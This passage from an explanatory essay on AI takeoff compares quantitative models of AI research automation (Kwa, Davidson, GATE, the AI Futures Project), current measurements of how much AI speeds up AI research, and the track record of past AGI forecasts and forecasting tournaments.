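Here *C* × *S* is the effective compute of the best AI, and *E* is the level at which AI can do half of all research tasks. As effective compute grows, *f* follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, and *v* sets how steeply the curve rises. Across Kwa's range for *v*, raising *f* from 50% to 99% takes between about a thousand and 240 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026 (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from computing power). If that rate held, the smaller increase would take less than three years and the larger about seven and a half.

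This equation closes the loop, because a higher *S* raises *f*, a higher *f* raises *R*, and a higher *R* makes *S* grow faster.

### What the model predicts

Most of the runs Kwa plotted reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s, in line with his median of 2032. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient as at the start.

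Most of that research output comes from computing power, which follows a fixed schedule in the model. Kwa assumes it grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, for a roughly thousandfold increase by 2035. With ζ at 0.65, this alone raises research output about 90-fold, compared with 3.2-fold from automating 99% of tasks. Even so, software efficiency in his plotted runs grows slower than exponentially, though still very fast. Automation in this model therefore mainly reduces how much diminishing returns slow progress.

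The date depends most on β and *v*. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, the median is about 2034. A slow rise in automation would push the median past 2036 by itself only if software had to become more than 37 times as efficient to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. The relative importance of labour and computing power has little effect because both are growing quickly.

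Past progress can be used to check β roughly, through the *returns to R&D*. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, the returns are 1 if software efficiency doubles when the number of researchers doubles, and 2 if it quadruples. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that software efficiency and the inputs to research have both been tripling each year, which gives returns of 1. In Kwa's equations, this corresponds to a β between 0.8 and 1, which would favour a date nearer 2034 than 2032. But the same paper cites an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, β would be between 0.4 and 0.5, so the data rule out little of Kwa's range.

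One of Kwa's cautious assumptions is that extra work on automated tasks can never make up for a shortage of work on the others. Another simplification makes progress faster, because in his first equation unlimited computing power gives unlimited research output even if labour stays fixed. The AI Futures Project avoids this by making labour and computing power slight complements, so a shortage of one limits the gain from more of the other.

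The project's model also separates coding from *research taste*, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from them. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of computing power for them. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. Kwa's model treats the two as one skill, so it can't represent a case in which AI writes nearly all the code while people still decide what is worth trying.

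Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim to base on inputs he describes as educated guesses. He also can't test the model against the past, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson built the same feedback into a larger model in 2023. Its inputs are now out of date, but he reported the result at each stage of the calculation, so it is easy to see how much the feedback contributes. The model uses the same gap as his simple calculation, about four orders of magnitude, though he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

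| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model, including AI's contribution | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs are uncertain | 3 years |

In Davidson's model, AI's contribution shortens takeoff from 12 years to 5. AI speeds up research on software and chips, and it raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. Unlike Kwa's model, Davidson's allows extra work on one task to partly make up for too little work on another.

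The takeoff estimate falls from five years to three because of how the uncertain inputs combine. The gap between 20% and 100% can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so simulations in which AGI is easy to build must have a small gap. This lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to four years. The median falls by another year because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be speeding up research when takeoff began.

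In the simulations, takeoff had a 10% chance of lasting less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 12.5 years. Davidson's own forecast had the same three-year median but a wider range, 0.3 to 20 years, because he allowed for sudden advances and for delays in training and deploying AI. For AI research tasks alone, his median was five years, because AI would probably reach the 20% mark earlier on those tasks.

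Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Cotra's model with the same training requirements. Besides AI's contribution to research, Davidson allowed for larger training budgets and for the use of enormous computing power to run AI systems after training. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, which is consistent with Crox's result of 2030.

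### Adding the wider economy

Davidson's and Kwa's models both depend heavily on how fast computing power grows. *GATE* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, presents a model that calculates that growth from investment. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute. This lets AI do more tasks, which raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into chips and research.

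GATE takes the gap in effective compute from Davidson and, like his model, sets the total requirement by Cotra's method. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. Its equation for software progress has the same form as Kwa's, but uses total research spending in place of labour and computing power. AI therefore speeds up research in GATE only by making the economy richer, which leaves more to spend on it. An AI that excelled at AI research but could do nothing else would hardly change the model's results.

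GATE also includes obstacles to growth that Kwa leaves out. Adding chips quickly costs disproportionately more, because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. About 30% of computing capacity wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Progress in software and hardware slows as each approaches its upper limit. Hardware improvements apply only to new chips, unlike software improvements, which also apply to every chip already in use.

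Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announced the model's first results, in which investment in computing exceeds 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time of the announcement. The modeled economy grows 2 to 20 times faster than its usual 3% a year, and AI can do most tasks within two decades. The AI Futures Project reports that AGI arrives in 2034 with GATE's median inputs.

These investment figures come from an imaginary planner who, in GATE's basic version, knows in advance how automation will unfold and spends whatever is best for consumers over the long run. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic and advises against treating any of the model's outputs as precise predictions. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of investment for 2025 at $25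 trillion, largely because full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays workers each year. Real investors can't be sure that automation will succeed, and investment is more cautious in GATE's optional version with uncertainty. The model explains well how investment could strengthen the feedback, but its basic version is a poor guide to how much companies will invest.

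### How much AI speeds up research now

According to Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant early sign of rapid progress is how much AI accelerates AI research. They suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. Whether AI has already done so depends on how automation is measured.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a lower range, 1.4 to 2 times, from a METR survey of technical workers.

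In Kwa's model, the share of tasks that AI does can be calculated directly from the speed-up of human work. If people work four times as fast, AI must be doing three-quarters of the tasks. The table converts each figure this way, again using an α of 0.25.

| Measure | Speed-up of human work | Implied automated share | Implied research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey of technical workers | 1.4–2 times | 29–50% | 1.1–1.2 times |
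| Estimates by Anthropic's researchers | 4 times | 75% | 1.4 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times | 88% | 1.7 times |

The higher figures are probably exaggerated. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code rather than their value. It puts the true gain in March at probably somewhat less than fourfold. But even if Anthropic's researchers are right about their own work, the equation implies that research output rose by only about 40%.

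METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests a larger effect. It has the pace of improvement doubling, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In Kwa's equation, AI would have to multiply human labour by about ten to raise research output 1.8 times, which means automating about 90% of research tasks. Kwa put the share at 25–50% in January. Automation may have advanced much faster than he expected, labour may matter more than his model assumes, or METR's index may exaggerate the improvement.

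OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This measures how quickly OpenAI is increasing its use of AI labour, but not how much useful research that labour produces. The share may also have started near zero.

Tests of particular research skills show large gains where success is easy to measure. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. AI agents in another project studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and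 the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. This is evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that their judgement is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong.

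If AI is better at some research tasks than others, the speedup it brings could be temporary. Suppose two steps each account for half the computation used in training, and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by slightly less than half. Further improvements to that step would save almost nothing, so progress would depend on the other one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore predicts spurts of growth, with AI helping most where checking results takes few resources.

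The same paper estimates that in September 2026 the feedback was still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15%, but since the launch of coding agents each point had raised it by only about 9%. This rough estimate depends on the speed-ups engineers report and on the index itself. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that recent gains on the index come more from mathematics, and thinks that the ability to do coding work independently matters more for starting the feedback.

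The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real tasks also suggests that the feedback is weak, since researchers can't hand over work that they have to check at every step. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it "very unlikely" that AI will go from doubling the speed of AI progress to multiplying it a hundredfold within a few years. One reason it gives is that language models show no sign of becoming far better than any human in a narrow field, as AlphaGo did at Go. Mythos Preview's result on the training program weakens that argument for at least one research task, although writing faster code is a small part of AI research.

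People who expect the feedback to strengthen cite how quickly the measurements are changing. The paper that gives the 9% estimate also finds ample evidence that the figure is rising. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks, so automating that work would produce compounding gains even if people still chose the research directions. Jack Clark, who heads the company's research institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without human help. Kwa's equation only partly supports Anthropic's argument. If people still do 5% of the tasks, automating the rest multiplies their labour by 20 but, with an α of 0.25, multiplies research output by only 2.1.

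## How fast would progress be after human level?

Once machines can do all AI research, better AI speeds up research without human labor limiting the pace. Progress could then accelerate, or it could slow down because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The outcome depends on whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before.

### The condition for acceleration

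Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour grows in step with software efficiency, *S*. As in Kwa's model, let research output rise with labour to the power *a*, and let each further gain get harder in proportion to *S* to the power *b*. Then

growth rate of S = constant × S^a ÷ S^b = constant × S^(a − b).

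Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the previous one, so as software improves, growth speeds up if *a* exceeds *b* and slows down if *b* exceeds *a*. In the table, *b* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| a | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10.1 years |

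Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.9 years, so a limit that the equation leaves out would have to stop the growth.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the first case *self-sustaining acceleration*, because progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. If *b* is larger than *a*, progress would slow down even if machines did all the research. The statistician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

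The ratio *a* ÷ *b* is the return to research labour, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed ever more research effort to keep growth steady, so *b* is above zero. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback could still overcome diminishing returns, citing the record of AI algorithms. In Kwa's model, by contrast, with the labour exponent of 0.25 used earlier, software progress slows unless computing power grows, even at 0.3, the lowest value in his range for diminishing returns.

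Progress can also be fast without accelerating. If automation suddenly multiplies a company's research output by five, its software improves five times as fast at first, even if every later doubling takes longer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model and adds the reverse case, in which the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself before anyone can see progress accelerate. In that model, companies that share their improvements can also reach self-sustaining feedback together when none would reach it alone.

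### How large could a software explosion be?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much progress would come from software alone. Their simulation has three main inputs: how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research, the return to further research, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

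Software alone would have to improve a great deal to produce this much progress, because recent progress also came from more computing power. At Epoch AI's figure of 10.7-fold a year, three years of progress is a gain of about 1,200-fold. To produce that gain in one year, software would have to improve six or seven times as fast as it has been. Ten years of progress would require software to become about 20 billion times as efficient.

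Nobody knows whether improvements that large exist. One of the two researchers explained in a reply to readers that this input came from asking various people how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, then having others review their guesses. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on the most dramatic explosions. Extending the range downwards would also put more probability on small ones. The 20% figure therefore depends heavily on a guess about limits that nobody can currently check by measurement.

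### Research taste and superintelligence

The AI Futures Project thinks the quality of research ideas matters more for takeoff than the number of AI workers. In the second stage of its model, AI already does all the coding, and its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, at which point it is a superhuman AI researcher. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good AI's taste is at the start, and how quickly it improves.

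The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. One milestone on the way is an AI that surpasses the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher surpasses the median one. Another is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, and Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its timeline forecasts.

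To see whether progress could sustain itself, the project considers a case in which AI does all the research and only its taste improves. The model's median values for *a* and *b* are then 0.248 and 0.315. When software efficiency doubles, taste gets about 19% better, but the next doubling needs about 24% more research effort, so growth slows by nearly 5%. Research speed doubles after about four doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes

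2^(0.315 ÷ 0.248 − 1) = 1.2

times as long as the last, or 20% longer. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter instead. In 17% they shrink at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

More computing power can still make the median case speed up, because it lets the company run more experiments. If a doubling of software efficiency takes six months and the company's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, computing power rises by about 60% during that doubling. That easily offsets the 5% slowdown, even with diminishing returns to experiments. If a doubling takes only two weeks, computing power rises by less than 4%, which is not quite enough to offset the slowdown. Growth in computing power therefore speeds up slow takeoffs more than fast ones, which is why the model gives less probability to both extremes than its predecessor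 did. With Lifland's inputs, and before he adjusted the results by hand, 26% of simulations got from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years.

The exponents are uncertain enough that successive doublings could get longer or shorter. The project estimated how fast taste improves from the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on other measures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested faster improvement. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of the rate from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much more valuable a top researcher's experiments are than a median researcher's from 3.7 times to 4 times. If *b* stays the same, these changes would make each doubling about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer. Kokotajlo's rate of 3 would make each doubling about 10% shorter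 than the last. The update also simulated the time it takes to retrain a model with better algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower.

### Do experiments hold research back?

The calculation with *a* and *b* assumes that adding AI researchers keeps producing more research on the same chips, but the researchers may have to wait for experiments to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and the rest went to experiments.

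Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. The table shows what happens when a company has 100 times as much labour and no more computing power, if the two inputs start with equal weight. The output is

(½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ),

and the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When the elasticity is exactly 1, output is the square root of labour times computing power.

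| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.866 | 6.7 times | 88 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 times | unlimited |

The second row matches the AI Futures Model's median assumption. When the elasticity is below 1, extra labour becomes less useful as it accumulates, so *a* falls during takeoff. Progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

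The direct evidence on this elasticity is poor. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, a fixed stock of chips can support fewer and fewer experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

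If a company spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on an input roughly indicates how strongly research output responds to that input. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. If software efficiency doubles whenever labour and computing power both double, the return to labour alone is one third, well below the threshold of 1. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to labour is about 0.7, still below the threshold.

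However, more efficient software can give a company smarter AI researchers as well as more of them. To reach the threshold, doubling software efficiency would have to raise effective labour eightfold in the first case and 2.7-fold in the second. A 2.7-fold increase seems possible if modest gains in intelligence are worth many extra workers, but needing an eightfold increase looks like a serious obstacle.

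People who expect a fast takeoff have other replies. Eth and Davidson conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop, despite the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer chips. A company that makes training ten times as efficient could also train an equally good system in a tenth of the time, though it would then give up some of the improvement in ability.

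A separate objection is that better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power. With 100 units of computing power, improving algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also grows. However, developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If they stopped getting more chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't need them.

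Data could also limit progress. Filtering the text used for training probably gives a one-time gain, whereas AI might be able to build new practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Together, these objections are a good reason not to estimate *a* from past progress, when labour, chips and data were all increasing, but none of them shows that takeoff must be slow.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

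*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test for self-sustaining acceleration that doesn't require knowing exactly how labour and computing power combine. It multiplies three quantities that can, in principle, be measured: the return to all research inputs together, the gain in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the number of points gained when software efficiency rises about 2.7-fold. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The paper uses 1 for the first quantity and 6.5 for the third, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

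Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported over those 16 points gives the observed figure of about 9% per point. Even if the fourfold gain is real, this figure is too high, because the researchers' labour is only part of research effort. If labour counts for a third, the figure falls to about 3%.

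The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and research inputs still only triple, the threshold drops to about 7%, which the generous 9% estimate would exceed but the 3% estimate would not. METR's November study of Anthropic allows another rough check. If AI raised research output 1.8-fold over about 15 points of progress, the gain was about 4% per point, again below both thresholds. The feedback therefore probably wasn't sustaining itself during this period, but an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise.

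In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce superintelligence in every field. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, where a computer can easily check the answer, while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement or scarce data. Software efficiency would then rise quickly, but the effect on the economy would be much smaller. However, a narrow system might discover a way to learn efficiently in new settings, and the acceleration would then spread to other fields.

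If the software feedback loop proves too weak, slower feedback loops could still accelerate progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which AI and robots expand the whole chain of production behind computing. Either could start gradually and later become very fast, and each might raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Because these loops require physical construction, people can obstruct them more easily. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

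### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The disagreement over takeoff predates these measurements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated it as a question about the returns to investing intelligence in more intelligence. Human ancestors gained enormous abilities over a short stretch of evolution with fairly modest changes to their brains, so he doubted that these returns diminish quickly. An AI that could improve its own design would reinvest each gain at once, without waiting for evolution or human institutions. He therefore expected that one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

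Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it. In response to the argument from evolution, he said that natural selection had not been trying to produce a technological species, whereas AI developers work directly on useful abilities. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's expectation, since the last doubling of world output before 2020 took 19 years.

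Progress before full automation has looked more like Christiano's picture. Measured capabilities have risen quickly but fairly smoothly, and AI has been speeding up research while people still direct it. Large jumps are also uncommon in the history of technology, and the median AI researcher gives only a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of human level. This is weaker evidence about what happens after full automation. Growth can be smooth and still become extremely fast once *a* exceeds *b*, so smooth progress up to now doesn't rule out a takeoff of a few months.

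Economic data fit Christiano's account less well. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has been growing at around 3%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If AI takes over its own research while the rest of the economy is still growing at its usual rate, the first one-year doubling, if it happens at all, may come before a complete four-year doubling.

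## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of how fast AI will develop after it reaches human level. Forecasts of when it will reach that level are almost as hard to score, because people disagree about whether it already has. In the Cybernews poll, about a fifth of the researchers said that AGI already exists.

Some forecasting questions name a judge so that they will get a definite answer. The Forecasting Research Institute will settle its AGI question by the majority opinion of its panel. A tournament it ran in 2022 asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and other experts at 9%. The answers to such questions will only show what the chosen judges believe. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. The forecasts that have resolved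 concern smaller steps, such as scores on particular tests.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are *calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, since a single forecast can't show whether 70% was right. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may not be able to tell which milestones to expect. For example, someone who knows that three in ten milestones will be met could be calibrated by giving every milestone a 30% chance.

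The *Brier score* also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives two events an 80% chance each, and only one happens. The score is

(0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 2 = 0.34.

Saying 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster would have done better to admit ignorance.

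Scoring against deadlines can make a good forecast look bad. If the second event happened a week after its deadline, the score would still be 0.34. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recommend turning each person's answers into a continuous curve, which gives a probability for every date instead of for only a few deadlines. Most of the scores below are based on deadlines.

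### A century of dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Twenty-one of the 62 predictions they classed as expert put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

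They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life. They attributed the poor record to a lack of feedback. People develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long to find out.

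The finding the paper became known for, that experts and amateurs make similar predictions, rests on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction was based on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil and Moravec therefore appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong has since sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

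| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the numbers in each are small. The difference doesn't show that the specialists are more accurate, because people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, and their optimism may have come before their expertise.

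Frequent predictions that AI is "twenty years away" are also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem. If AI had the same 3.4% chance of arriving each year, a sensible forecaster in 1960, 1980 or 2000 would have put the median twenty years away. A stronger criticism is that forecasters hardly took account of what researchers had learned. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the data, shows that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, though six predictions from before 1980 were probably more optimistic than the later ones.

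Those six make the early researchers look more optimistic than the larger group in Michie's poll was. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares eleven surveys, and Michie's poll has the third-longest median wait, at fifty years. People who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public, so public predictions are probably somewhat earlier than general opinion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates the difference at less than a decade. But Michie's respondents were also too optimistic, since their median date of 2022 passed without a computer of adult human intelligence.

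### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

The most famous forecasts by individuals came from comparing computers with the brain. Moravec first predicted 2010, which was wrong, and later 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg predicted dates in the late 2020s. His second forecast and theirs could still prove right. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record, because the three forecasters seem to have done better than most people of their time would have.

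However, a forecast isn't a success just because it hasn't failed yet. Neither Kurzweil's prediction nor a prediction of 2100 has failed so far. The years without AGI do count slightly against early dates. Suppose that in 2000 one person gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2026 and another gave it 10%. If it hasn't arrived, the first person had given that outcome a 60% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the second forecast by a factor of 1.5.

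The evidence for Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts has to come from how capable AI now is. In 2000, few people would have expected machines to write most of the code at an AI company by 2026, but anyone who forecast AGI in the late 2020s had to expect something similar. This is real evidence in their favour, but they also benefit from hindsight. With 95 predictions spread over a century, a few were bound to fall close to any date that later seemed plausible, and people remember those. Moravec's two dates are also thirty years apart, although he used the same general method for both, so the method alone can't explain much of a forecast's accuracy.

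Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 will be easier to check. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* reports a later study that used Kurzweil's predictions as one of five cases. The study concluded that experts in general are overconfident and that models do better than their unaided judgement.

### Milestones from the researcher surveys

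In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years later. He allowed a year for a laboratory to build a system after a task became feasible. He estimated that the median answers implied about nine tasks would be done by then, and he judged that AI had done ten.

The researchers were nearly right about how many tasks AI would do, but less accurate about which ones. In Levermore's table, they gave eight tasks at least an even chance, and AI had done four of them. It had also done six of the 24 tasks they thought less likely.

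| | Done by February 2023 | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| At least an even chance | Grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions, winning at poker | StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |
| Less than an even chance | Six tasks, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech | 18 tasks, including assembling LEGO and writing a bestseller |

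AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The StarCraft task was harder than it sounds because the AI had to play from a video of the screen.

The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored about the same. Levermore's method understates the researchers' accuracy because it counts any probability from 10% to 49% as 10%. He also tested whether they had been generally too hopeful or too cautious. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, but he did this only once. The average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would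 come first.

These results depend on Levermore's judgement of what counts as done. He thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. By mid-2026 the median date had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, so repeating the exercise now would give a much better test.

Researchers' later forecasts about coding also look too cautious. In 2023 they gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a payment website from scratch and of fine-tuning a language model by itself. Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI about their coding agents suggest that both are already feasible, although those reports aren't tests of these two tasks.

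Physical tasks have mostly taken longer than forecast. The median researcher in 2016 thought AI would fold laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, but Levermore found no sign that it could. This helps explain why the predicted dates for most of the 2016 tasks were later in the 2023 survey. Part of the change is artificial, though, because Grace and colleagues repeated the 2016 tasks even if AI might already have done them, and the curves they fit to the answers can only give dates after the survey.

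### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
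|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

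The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones. Their probabilities put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent, and at 2.3% if they were linked as closely as possible.

Superforecasters and experts also overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

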